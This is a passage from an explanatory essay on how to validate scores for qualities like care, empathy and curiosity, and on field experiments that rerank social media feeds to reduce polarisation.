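| Validity | What it requires | A result that would count against the score |
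|---|---|---|
| Face | The scores look plausible | An app where nobody answers requests for help beats one where most people get help |
| Content | The score covers all of the construct and nothing else | The question ignores whether the help was any use |
| Convergent | The score agrees with other sound measures of the same construct | Members who give high ratings got no more help than the rest, according to their neighbours |
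| Discriminant | The score doesn't follow other constructs more closely than it should | Ratings of care rise and fall with ratings of the app's appearance |
| Predictive | The score predicts related things that its makers didn't use to build it | Members who felt looked after are no readier to ask for help again |

Face validity is only a first check, because many bad measures look plausible. An implausible result is still worth taking seriously. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model rated his effectiveness at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teachers rarely change that much in a year.

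For content validity, a good example to follow is the CARE (Consultation and Relational Empathy) Measure, a questionnaire patients use to rate a doctor's empathy. *Determinants of patient enablement at primary health care centres in central Ethiopia* lists its ten questions. They cover whether the doctor put the patient at ease, let them tell their story, listened, took an interest in them as a person, understood their concerns, showed care and compassion, was positive, explained things well, helped them take control, and involved them in decisions. Only one of the ten is about care and compassion. The neighbourhood app's single question leaves out most of this, including whether anyone understood what the member needed.

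*Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* explains that patients can also answer "does not apply". The app should allow this too, because a member who needed nothing last month has nothing to rate. It should probably not ask members whether it is trying to help neighbours, because they may misjudge its aims. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites research by Dokoupil and Peska in which users' ideas of a recommender's objectives differed substantially from its real ones.

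Convergent validity requires a second measure that works in a different way. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring something, and validity is agreement between two very different ways. Asking Ruth the same question twice tests only reliability. To get some evidence of validity, the app could ask her neighbour whether he brought the soup.

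Two measures can also agree because they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that estimates whether defendants will offend again. Several systems that count arrests instead of crimes would probably agree with one another, even though all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, a count of hearts and an automatic compassion score might both be high for a thread in which nobody offers Ruth any supper.

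A test fails on discriminant validity when it correlates too highly with tests of other qualities. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. In the figures they reprint, three parts of the test had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another and 0.36 with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The test had not measured anything separate from general intelligence.

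Testing predictive validity requires information from outside the score, and field experiments can provide the strongest evidence. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree, so a care score doesn't simply pass or fail overall. These checks are still needed when software replaces the raters, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that act as judges.

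### Can the score distinguish between algorithms?

A questionnaire can measure individual people's experiences well and still be useless for comparing products. If every chat assistant on the market had the same average score on the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, the scale's Cronbach's alpha could still be 0.956, but the scale would not help anyone choose between them. A comparison of algorithms needs a different figure:

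reliability = V(algorithms) / (V(algorithms) + V(raters) / n)

V(algorithms) is the variance of the algorithms' true average scores, V(raters) is the variance of individual ratings of the same algorithm, and n is the number of ratings per algorithm.

Suppose the two variances are 0.04 and 1.2. The algorithms' true averages then typically differ from the overall average by about 0.2 points, while individual ratings of one algorithm typically differ from its average by about 1.1 points.

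30 ratings each: 0.04 / (0.04 + 1.2/30) = 0.50

300 ratings each: 0.04 / (0.04 + 1.2/300) = 0.91

With 30 ratings, half of the variation in the published averages is due to chance. The invented variances are realistic, at least for films. The average satisfaction scores of Sun and colleagues' six recommenders had a variance of about 0.03, and individual answers varied by about a point.

Doctors seem to differ more than the algorithms in the invented example. *How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability* analysed ratings of nine doctors by 252 patients, who used a Japanese version of the CARE Measure. A reliability of 0.8 required 38 ratings per doctor, which implies that the variance between doctors was about a tenth of the variance among one doctor's patients. In the invented example the ratio is one to thirty, so the same reliability would require 120 ratings per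 algorithm.

Collecting more ratings reduces noise but not bias. A survey that only keen users answer stays biased however many of them respond. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of the heights people report on dating websites. Toma and colleagues found that both men and women exaggerate their height there, but men do so more often and by a larger amount.

Bias can even make a score look more reliable. Suppose that half of the 0.04 variance between algorithms exists only because some apps' customers rate more generously. With 300 ratings, the formula still gives a reliability of 0.91, because it counts any lasting difference between the averages. The algorithms themselves would account for only 0.02 of the total variance of 0.044, or about 45%.

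A handful of platforms is also a small sample, however many people answer. Suppose researchers want to know whether more people get help on platforms with higher care scores. They have only one pair of numbers per platform. With five platforms, the correlation would have to reach 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with 0.44 for 20 platforms.

Five platforms are also too few to show reliably how much platforms differ in general. If five true averages had a variance of 0.04, the variance among all similar platforms could plausibly be anywhere from 0.014 to 0.33, assuming a bell-shaped distribution. The reliability of 30 ratings could then be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.89. The Japanese estimate has the same weakness because it rests on nine doctors. A company could get a larger sample by testing dozens of versions of its own algorithm, but the results might not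 apply to other companies' algorithms.

### A worked example: curiosity

Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, validated a score for a quality that is nearly as hard to observe as care. They wanted to calculate how curious a given film would make a person, using only that person's viewing history. They started from Loewenstein's (1994) theory that curiosity comes from noticing a gap between what one knows and what one wants to know. People who know nothing about a subject can't tell that anything is missing.

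The researchers turned this theory into three quantities. The information gap, g, is the distance between the film and the person's viewing history, on a kind of map that places similar films close together. The surrounding context, f, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher if the person has watched many films close to this one. The reference gap, τ, is the average gap of the films they have watched, with more weight on recent ones. The score is:

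curiosity = f × exp(−(g − τ(1 − f))² / 2σ²)

The exponential part is a bell curve. It equals 1 when g is τ(1 − f) and falls towards 0 on either side, and σ sets how wide the curve is. With σ = 1.2 and a viewer whose τ is 4, the ideal distance for films with f = 0.5 is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A film at that distance scores 0.5, while one at a distance of 4 scores 0.12. Any film with f = 0 scores 0, whatever its distance.

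Infinitely many formulas would satisfy the five principles that Li and Tuzhilin draw from the theory, and they added further assumptions to arrive at this simple one. The formula also ignores anything people learned elsewhere, which weakens its content validity. Someone who has read every Agatha Christie novel but watched no detective films would get a score near zero for all the adaptations.

To test the score, the researchers surveyed 300 people and dropped 17 who failed an attention check. The other 283 each saw 15 film recommendations. For each film, they answered three questions about their curiosity on a scale from 1 to 7. They also answered one question each about how new the film was to them, how surprising the recommendation was, and how much they already knew about it. The three curiosity answers had an alpha between 0.83 and 0.94, so it was reasonable to average them.

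The calculated score had a correlation of 0.636 with reported curiosity when it used the gap sizes the researchers had planned when choosing the films, and 0.598 when it used gaps computed by software. Three rival formulas from earlier research had correlations of 0.589, 0.603 and 0.611. Li and Tuzhilin compare these with the 0.636 and conclude that their measure is better. But a platform would have only computed gaps, and two of the three rivals had correlations higher than 0.598. Other ways of representing the films or measuring distance gave correlations from 0.251 to 0.621, so the result depends a good deal on choices that aren't determined by the theory.

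The discriminant test checked whether the score adds information beyond novelty and unexpectedness. In a regression that allowed for each person's tendency to rate high or low, the score still predicted curiosity, but perceived novelty and unexpectedness no longer did. Adding the score to a model that already contained those two explained about 24 percentage points more of the variation in curiosity, while neither of them added more than 3.

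This is strong evidence that the score isn't just another measure of novelty. It doesn't rule out that the score measures liking, since nobody asked participants how much they expected to enjoy each film. A person who wants to know more about *Ocean's Thirteen* may just enjoy heist films. However, participants also named a film they loved and imagined a recommendation as similar to it as possible. Their average curiosity about that recommendation was only 1.48 out of 7, though they would presumably have liked the film.

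The theory also makes predictions that the rival formulas don't. It predicts that curiosity will peak at a smaller distance when people have more related knowledge. As predicted, curiosity peaked at a distance of 2.80 where people had little related knowledge and at 1.87 where they had more. Films about which people had almost no related knowledge scored 1.41, also as predicted. These results support the measure better than its overall correlation does. Two films that should have provoked equal curiosity scored 1.61 and 1.60, but this is weaker evidence because both scores were so near the bottom of the scale that they had little room to differ.

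The field evidence comes from a month-long experiment in 2021 on a large Asian video platform, with 516,201 users. One group got the platform's usual recommender, and the other got a version that also ranked videos by a simplified curiosity score. That version raised the click-through rate by 2.75 percentage points, the share of recommended videos that people finished by 1.97 points, and viewing time by 0.71 minutes per recommendation. The gains were larger for people with long viewing histories and recent activity. The theory predicts this, although any recommender has more data on such people.

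Nobody asked these viewers whether they were curious. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, viewing time can rise in the same way if videos merely become harder to stop watching. The experiment also didn't include any of the rival formulas, so a little more variety of any kind might have worked just as well. The experiment established that the new ranking increased engagement, but not that it increased curiosity.

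### The same study for care

A similar study of care would start by choosing one meaning of the word. For Ruth's app, care might mean that a neighbour notices what someone needs and provides it in a way that suits them. The calculated score could then combine how soon somebody made a definite offer, how well the offer matched the request, and whether both people confirmed that the help had arrived.

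About 300 members who had asked for help would rate the responses they received. Three questions would cover care, for example whether the neighbour had understood what they needed. Others would cover the warmth of the wording, how easy the app was to use, and how much the member liked it. The researchers would then check whether the calculated score predicted the care ratings after allowing for the other answers. They should also compare it with simpler measures, such as the number of replies, the number of hearts and an automatic compassion score, using only data that the app has. If the number of replies predicts the care ratings just as well, the app's makers could use that instead.

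The most useful part to copy would be testing predictions that don't follow from rival measures. An offer of supper should count for a lot on the day Ruth leaves hospital and for little two months later, when she can cook again. If the wording were the same both times, a compassion score would be the same too. If Ruth's ratings and the calculated score both dropped, that would be the same kind of evidence as the moving peak in curiosity. The study should also include cases that ought to score near the bottom, such as when someone receives forty hearts but no soup.

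The field experiment would need to include survey questions about care, whereas the curiosity experiment had none about curiosity. The survey should cover the neighbours who offered help as well as everyone who asked for it.

The effect of a person's mood is harder to average out in ratings of care than in ratings of films. Researchers can show the same film to hundreds of people, but each request for supper happens once, and only the person who made it can say whether the response suited them. Researchers therefore need ratings of many requests from many people.

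### The halo effect

People who like a product tend to rate it highly on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. E. L. Thorndike described it in 1920, when he argued that a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices was unreasonably high.

A high correlation alone doesn't prove a halo effect, because the two qualities might really go together. Campbell and Fiske propose measuring several qualities by several methods and comparing all the correlations. They reprint Kelley and Krey's 1934 figures on schoolchildren's personalities. Other pupils judged each child's courtesy, honesty and other traits, and a word-association test was meant to measure the same traits.

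| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Courtesy and honesty, both from pupils' judgements | 0.74 |
| Courtesy from pupils' judgements and from the word test | 0.13 |
| Honesty from pupils' judgements and from the word test | 0.12 |

If both methods had measured courtesy well, the two courtesy scores would have correlated more strongly with each other than courtesy did with honesty. They didn't, partly because the word test's reliability for courtesy was only 0.28, and an unreliable measure can't correlate strongly with anything. Statisticians correct for this by dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The correction raises the correlation between the two courtesy scores from 0.13 to about 0.27, but it also raises the one between courtesy and honesty from 0.74 to about 0.91. The pupils had apparently judged something close to a single trait,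 perhaps how much they liked the child.

The same thing could easily happen to a care score. Suppose each member's rating of the app's care is the sum of the care they received (variance 1), their general liking for the app (variance 2) and chance (variance 1). Their rating of its speed has the same structure, with speed in place of care. Even if care and speed are unrelated, the two ratings will have a correlation of 2/4, or 0.5.

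More questions about care would not help, because the same liking would affect all the answers. That liking would also raise alpha, which would make the questionnaire look better. *Perceived Relational Empathy and Resilience in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports an alpha of 0.962 for the Italian version of the CARE Measure, with a single factor explaining 74.82% of the variance in its answers. The ten questions could produce these figures because they capture one real quality, or because patients form one overall impression of the doctor and answer every question accordingly.

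A second method can help separate the two explanations. In *Training residents in patient-centred communication and empathy*, patients rated trainee doctors on the CARE Measure, and a trained observer rated the doctors' communication, including their empathy, from video recordings. Agreement between methods like these is often poor. Campbell and Fiske describe a study in which military officers and their subordinates both rated the officers' leadership. The two groups' ratings of the same quality correlated more strongly than ratings of different qualities for only one of 11 qualities, and that correlation was only 0.29.

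Some members of the neighbourhood app could rate its care and others its speed, so that one person's liking for the app can't affect both ratings. But if the app has a good reputation, both groups may still rate it generously. Asking people how much they like the app and statistically subtracting the effect of liking would also remove some of what the care rating is meant to measure, because being looked after is a good reason to like an app.

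### When groups use a scale differently

Suppose older members rate the same treatment half a point higher than younger ones, and older members make up 80% of one app's respondents but 20% of another's. The first app will score 0.3 points higher (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5) even if both treat everyone equally well. This gap is larger than the typical 0.2-point distance from the average in the earlier example. Researchers can fix this by comparing the apps within each age group, as long as they know that age is the problem.

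Translation also makes scores harder to compare. *The Chinese-version of the CARE Measure reliably differentiates between doctors* (Mercer, Fung and colleagues, 2011) tested a translation with 984 patients of 20 doctors in Hong Kong. Its result and the Japanese one are good evidence that the questionnaire can distinguish between doctors within each place, but they don't show that 40 points out of 50 means the same in Hong Kong as in Japan. The Ethiopian study put totals of 38 to 50 in its highest category, and that cut-off would apply in another country only if patients there used the numbers in the same way.

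Researchers can find out by having people in both countries rate the same short written cases, such as a neighbour who brings soup a day late. If one group rates every case 0.6 points higher, the researchers can subtract 0.6 from that group's scores. If the difference varies from case to case, no single correction will work. The Chinese and English versions of the empathy scale for technology seem to have this second problem, because the two groups agreed about the empathic systems and disagreed widely about the plain ones. The groups may also disagree about what good care is. Where people value promptness more, late soup is worse care, and a correction would hide that difference.

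### Making the algorithm worse on purpose

The checks in this section cost very different amounts, so it makes sense to do the cheap ones first. For the neighbourhood app, a sensible order would be:

1. Write down which meaning of care the score covers and which results would count against it.
2. Ask a few dozen members to explain their answers, and rewrite any question that they misunderstand.
3. Collect enough ratings to distinguish between versions of the algorithm, then repeat the survey a few weeks later to see whether the scores hold.
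4. Compare the ratings with reports from the neighbours who helped, and with ratings of liking and ease of use.
5. Have different groups of members rate the same written cases.
6. Give some members a deliberately worsened version of the algorithm.
7. Check whether the score predicts how members are doing some months later.

The worsened version is useful because the researchers know in advance that a sound care score must fall when care gets worse. The actual score may not fall, though. In Edwin Chen's story about degraded recommenders, user satisfaction went up, and Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that users may fail to notice even large effects of controls that work. Even if the score does fall, members might be marking down anything that annoys them, so the experiment also needs other versions for comparison.

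| Version | What changes | What a sound care score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | Serve as the baseline |
| Worse for care | Requests for help reach fewer nearby members | Fall |
| Slower | Pages take longer to load | Stay about the same |
| Warmer in tone | The app adds friendly messages, but no more help arrives | Stay about the same |

If the score falls as much for a slower version of the app as for a version that is worse for care, it is probably measuring irritation. If it rises when the app adds friendly messages, it is measuring tone.

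With a rater variance of 1.2, the experiment needs about 470 ratings per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 points. With 30 ratings per version, the chance is about 11%, so a company that saw no fall in such a small test would have learned very little. The app should also assign whole neighbourhoods to each version, since Ruth's experience depends on which requests her neighbours see. This requires more ratings, because people in the same neighbourhood tend to have similar experiences.

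The researchers must also confirm that the worsened version reduced care. If members got much less help and the score stayed the same, the score has failed. An unchanged score is to be expected if they got as much help as before.

Reducing the help that reaches someone like Ruth would be wrong, so the experiment should cover only minor requests, such as borrowing a ladder. It should last a week or two and include only members who have agreed to take part. A company can also check the score against past faults. If a bug stopped requests from reaching neighbours for a week in March, a valid care score should have fallen that week and recovered after the repair.

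## What happens when feeds are changed to serve these qualities?

A platform that trusts its care score would presumably want to rank posts by it. Nobody seems to have tried this with a validated score. But researchers have changed people's feeds to favour posts with respectful or compassionate wording, or to hide political hostility, and measured the effect on readers. Others have worked out what a feed would contain if it followed users' stated wishes.

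### Ranking by what people say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter users wanted to see with what the site showed them. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from each of 806 users' ranked feeds and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Users then went through all 20 or so in random order, saying whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one and answering questions about its politics and how it made them feel.

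Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one answer and the average.) But they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political tweets expressed far more anger, and ranked tweets also left readers with a worse opinion of the political side they opposed. Yet Twitter's A/B tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer.

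The researchers also used the answers to simulate a different feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the most points. Tweets in the resulting feed expressed more happiness, less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political sides than those in Twitter's feed.

But almost all of that drop was in hostility towards the reader's own side. The amount aimed at the other side stayed about the same, and the feed contained fewer tweets from the other side overall. Something similar could happen in Ruth's neighbourhood group if dog owners chose their own posts. They might remove the complaints about dogs and keep the ones about cyclists. The dog owners would have more pleasant feeds, but the cyclists would be no better off.

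The original simulation broke ties between tweets at random, and ties were common because the rating had only three possible answers. If someone says yes to 14 tweets out of 20, for example, four of the 14 are left out at random. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility towards the other side and no longer gave extra space to the reader's own side. A rating of what people want for themselves may therefore need to be combined with a rule about how posts treat others.

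Nobody used either of these simulated feeds, and both drew on only 20 tweets per person, about half of which Twitter's ranking had chosen. A platform could choose from many more tweets, and people might welcome civil posts from the other side if any were available.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users described earlier, compared feeds with people's general values. Its result was less favourable to the ranked feed than Milli and colleagues' overall figure. The difference may be partly due to what the researchers asked, since someone who values humility may still want to see tweets from a boastful footballer.

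### What platforms have learned from surveys

Platforms have used survey answers in live rankings, but they publish little about the results. The best account is Cunningham and colleagues' write-up of a workshop with 18 experts from seven major platforms. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, the experts agreed that many platforms predict people's answers to questions about single posts, such as Facebook's question about whether a post was worth their time, and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention (how many users keep coming back).

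That fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people who get too little from a site eventually stay away. The experts also said that survey answers usually correlate with measures of harmful or rule-breaking content, which the industry calls "integrity metrics". A ranking based on the answers might therefore reduce such content without targeting it.

These people know the systems well, but their agreement is no substitute for published experiments, and we can't tell from "can improve" how often there was no improvement. Engagement also still dominates the rankings, so we can learn little from the workshop about what would happen if a platform relied mainly on ratings.

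### Five new feeds on three platforms

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues changed real feeds for six months. They held a competition for alternative ranking algorithms, or "rankers", and chose three entries with help from expert judges. The team added two more rankers, partly funded by Jigsaw and based on Jigsaw's attributes.

| Ranker | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts and comments up if they scored well on six of Jigsaw's attributes, including compassion |
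| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved them down for things like insults and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy expectations about a party, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
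| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed |

Participants installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first 50 or so posts to the team's server, which changed the list and sent it back. The server took half a second for everyone, including a control group whose feeds it didn't change, so the delay couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

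About 255,000 people started the screening survey, about 17,000 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and made up the final sample. They answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the November 2024 election, and in the week before the inauguration in January 2025. Only 3,739 completed the last survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But the sample was limited to people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer and were willing to let researchers rearrange their feeds for $10.

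The two rankers based on Jigsaw's software differ only in what they subtract:

Uprank Bridging: score = B

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic: score = B − ½P − ½T

B is the average of a post's scores for reasoning, personal stories, affinity (mentioning shared interests or outlooks), compassion, respect and curiosity. P is the average of its scores for divisive persuasion, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T is the average of its scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

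Suppose one neighbour writes to Ruth, "You poor thing, I know just how you feel, those idiots at the hospital should never have sent you home," and another posts a recipe for people who can't stand for long. The message has B = 0.5, P = 0.3 and T = 0.4, and the recipe has B = 0.3, P = 0 and T = 0. Uprank Bridging puts the message first. The other ranker subtracts half of P and half of T from B, so the message scores 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.15 and the recipe comes first with 0.3.

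Some of the scores behind these rankers were questionable. The team had planned to include nuance as an attribute but dropped it after finding that the software mostly picked out long comments. They also did not systematically check Diverse Approval's estimates of what Republicans and Democrats would value.

### What happened to polarisation and empathy

The main outcome was affective polarisation, which is how much more people like their own party than the other one. Participants rated their warmth towards each party's voters from 0 to 100 degrees, and said how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The next table shows the effects on an index of these answers, on people's reported experiences and on time spent. The two survey columns are in standard deviations and the others are in minutes a day. An asterisk means chance alone would produce an effect at least this large less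 than 5% of the time.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Experience index | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
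| All five together, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.051. This is a very small effect. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen person with a changed feed would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 50.8% of the time.

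Stray and colleagues also express the result in degrees. People felt about 40 degrees warmer towards their own party than towards the other, and the gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change would undo two and a half years of growth. That comparison is fair, but 1.5 degrees is less than 4% of the gap, and the narrowing isn't statistically significant at the 5% level when analysed separately from the friendship questions.

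The index also combines two changes that people might value quite differently. Participants became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts. The index counts the cooling as a reduction in polarisation, though few people would call it prosocial on its own. However, general trust in other people rose a little, which suggests that participants hadn't simply come to like everyone less.

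Empathy between groups didn't change detectably. The survey measured it by asking how far people agreed with two statements, one about finding it difficult to see the other party's point of view and one about the importance of trying. The estimated effect was 0.012 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.07. This rules out a large effect, but the study could easily have missed one as small as the effect on polarisation.

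### Why did people's experience get worse?

The experience index fell by 0.038 standard deviations, where a lower value means a worse overall experience. The index combines answers to the four Neely questions, two about good experiences and two about bad ones, which were asked separately about Facebook, X and Reddit and covered the previous two weeks.

A fall in the index doesn't show which of the four experiences changed. People may have seen more that upset them, or they may have felt fewer connections with others, which would matter more for a care score. Publishing the four results separately would show which it was.

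The evidence for the fall in experience is firmer than the evidence for the fall in polarisation. The team planned to test ten main outcomes, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. A strict correction for ten tests requires a p-value below 0.005 for each. On the published figures, the fall in experience would meet that threshold, but the fall in polarisation would not. The correction is arguably too strict for polarisation, since most of the rankers were designed to reduce it.

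Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the fall in experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news makes people feel bad, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. Displacement can't be the whole explanation, because Add News removed nothing, though it pushed other posts further down, and Diverse Approval replaced many posts but hardly affected the index. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team adds in a blog post about the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that it never really tested the rankers on users beforehand. If so, some of the damage might be easy to repair.

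The fall was also larger among Democrats, at about 0.050 standard deviations compared with 0.015 for everyone else. Their candidate lost the election halfway through the experiment, so extra political news may have been especially unwelcome to them. That is only a guess, but if it's right, people might have rated the same feed quite differently in another year.

"Add News" had the best estimated effect on polarisation but the worst on the experience index. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" looks like the best compromise, because it had nearly the same effect on polarisation without a significant fall in the experience index.

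### Did the new feeds cost the platforms time?

According to the published totals, people spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Participants averaged only a few minutes a day on these sites in the browser, so the changes were roughly 7% for Facebook and 11% for Reddit and X. Stray and colleagues conclude that making a feed better for society doesn't always make it worse for business. The team doesn't know why X differed.

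The totals need some caution because the paper's supplement reports effects for the two Jigsaw-based rankers combined that are almost identical, to the third decimal place, to those for all five rankers. One set may have been misplaced. A simple average of the five separate effects gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook, a rise of 0.13 on X and a fall of 0.12 on Reddit. These changes go in the same directions as the totals, but the increase on X is less than half as large. The increase also didn't hold for every ranker, since Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute a day.

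The time figures, like other measures of engagement, show what a platform might lose by making a change, but they don't measure how good the feed was for its users.

### More compassionate posts, but no detectable effect

Uprank Bridging is the most instructive of the five rankers for anyone who wants to build a care score. It did what its designers intended, moving a typical post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. The compassion software also seems to have recognised compassionate text fairly well. It would score a compassionate comment higher than one without compassion about 91% of the time.

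The feed's own scores improved, so a platform that judged it by the average score of the posts near the top would have reported a clear success. But the ranker had no significant effect on any of the eight survey measures in the supplement, which included polarisation, empathy, trust, well-being and people's experiences on the platforms.

This is the difference between scoring content and scoring its effects. Kind words written to Ruth may have helped her, but the experiment surveyed only people who had installed the extension, and she probably hadn't.

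The result leaves open whether favouring compassionate posts helps. Compassion supplied only a sixth of the score, so a well-argued post about interest rates could easily rank above a kind one. The confidence interval for the change in polarisation runs from a fall of about 0.05 to a rise of about 0.02, a range that includes the effect of the version that also moved hostile posts down. Stray and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions. This experiment can't establish whether moving hostile posts down matters more than promoting kind ones.

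A platform can still use content scores to build a feed, but it shouldn't count a higher average compassion score as evidence that anyone is better off.

### Hiding hostile posts for a week

An earlier experiment on X had a larger effect in much less time. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under another title) studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers' browser extension treated a post as harmful if it had at least four of these features.

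After three days without changes, the extension altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved the harmful posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added about 11 such posts a day. People who saw fewer harmful posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees cooler. Both results are only just significant, and the confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But chance is a less likely explanation because opposite changes had opposite effects of similar size.

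Piccardi and colleagues' 2.11 degrees is the rise in people's warmth towards the other party. Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees is the fall in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, and about half of that fall seems to have come from people cooling towards their own side. Measured by warmth towards the other party alone, the effect in Piccardi and colleagues' earlier experiment was perhaps three times as large, although Stray and colleagues treat the two figures as similar.

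The amount of exposure could explain much of this. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X daily in the browser and excluded anyone whose feed had little politics in it. Participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, although half had it open for less than 20. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people averaged only about eight and a half minutes of active use a day across all three sites, and many didn't use X at all. When the team left out everyone who had used X before the changes began, the fall in polarisation was only 0.015 standard deviations and no longer significant.

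Piccardi and colleagues also asked about emotions both during use and afterwards. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer harmful posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. When the researchers asked at the end how people had felt on social media during the week, they found no significant difference. The relief may have been brief, or people may have forgotten it, which is another reason to ask at both times.

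Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. This makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also means a feed can change how people feel about each other without their noticing, so a platform can't rely on complaints to detect such effects.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky lets people outside the company build feeds for its users, so researchers can replace the ranking entirely instead of rearranging what a company sends. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues had 2,000 politically committed Americans use one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another put the newest first. The third reduced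 the prominence of extreme political users and toxic posts, and favoured constructive posts.

The engagement feed contained 5% more moralised, emotional and group-against-group content than the newest-first feed before the election, and 23% more afterwards. The third feed contained 6% to 7% less of this content than the engagement feed, and its users judged more accurately what other people considered acceptable in political discussion. But the third feed didn't significantly change how much hostility people perceived between the parties.

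That last result doesn't contradict the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Brady and colleagues designed their study to detect effects of 0.20 standard deviations, about seven times the fall in polarisation that the Challenge found, so they would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the Challenge's.

More surprisingly, people rated the content in the third feed as slightly less enjoyable, yet their overall enjoyment of Bluesky held steady or rose. After the election, the engagement feed made people enjoy Bluesky less. A platform that added up ratings of individual posts could therefore choose a feed that people like less as a whole. A few infuriating posts may spoil the experience even when the rest are good, or people may enjoy a site more when they think better of its other users. Either way, it makes sense to ask people about the whole feed as well as individual posts.

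Engagement with toxic posts also came mostly from a few people. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with one, and the most active 5% (100 of the 2,000 participants) produced 75% of that engagement. A system that treats engagement as evidence of what people want could get most of its evidence for toxic posts from those 100 people, whereas a survey would count each of them once.

### A sleep campaign that kept people up

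A well-meant change can also backfire when the recommender learns from people's reactions to it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to rest. It did this for a randomly chosen group of users, so the researchers could compare them with everyone else.

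Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group that got the reminders, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them these videos, it collected little data that could correct the mistake. The campaign put celebrities into their feeds, and many users watched. The new viewing data raised the recommender's estimates, so it kept showing them celebrity videos after the boost ended.

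The random assignment is good evidence that the campaign caused the extra use. The researchers' explanation is less certain, although they support it by showing that the platform's recommendations changed afterwards. They also point out that the new recommendations may have suited people's tastes better, which is not entirely good if it keeps them on the platform late at night.

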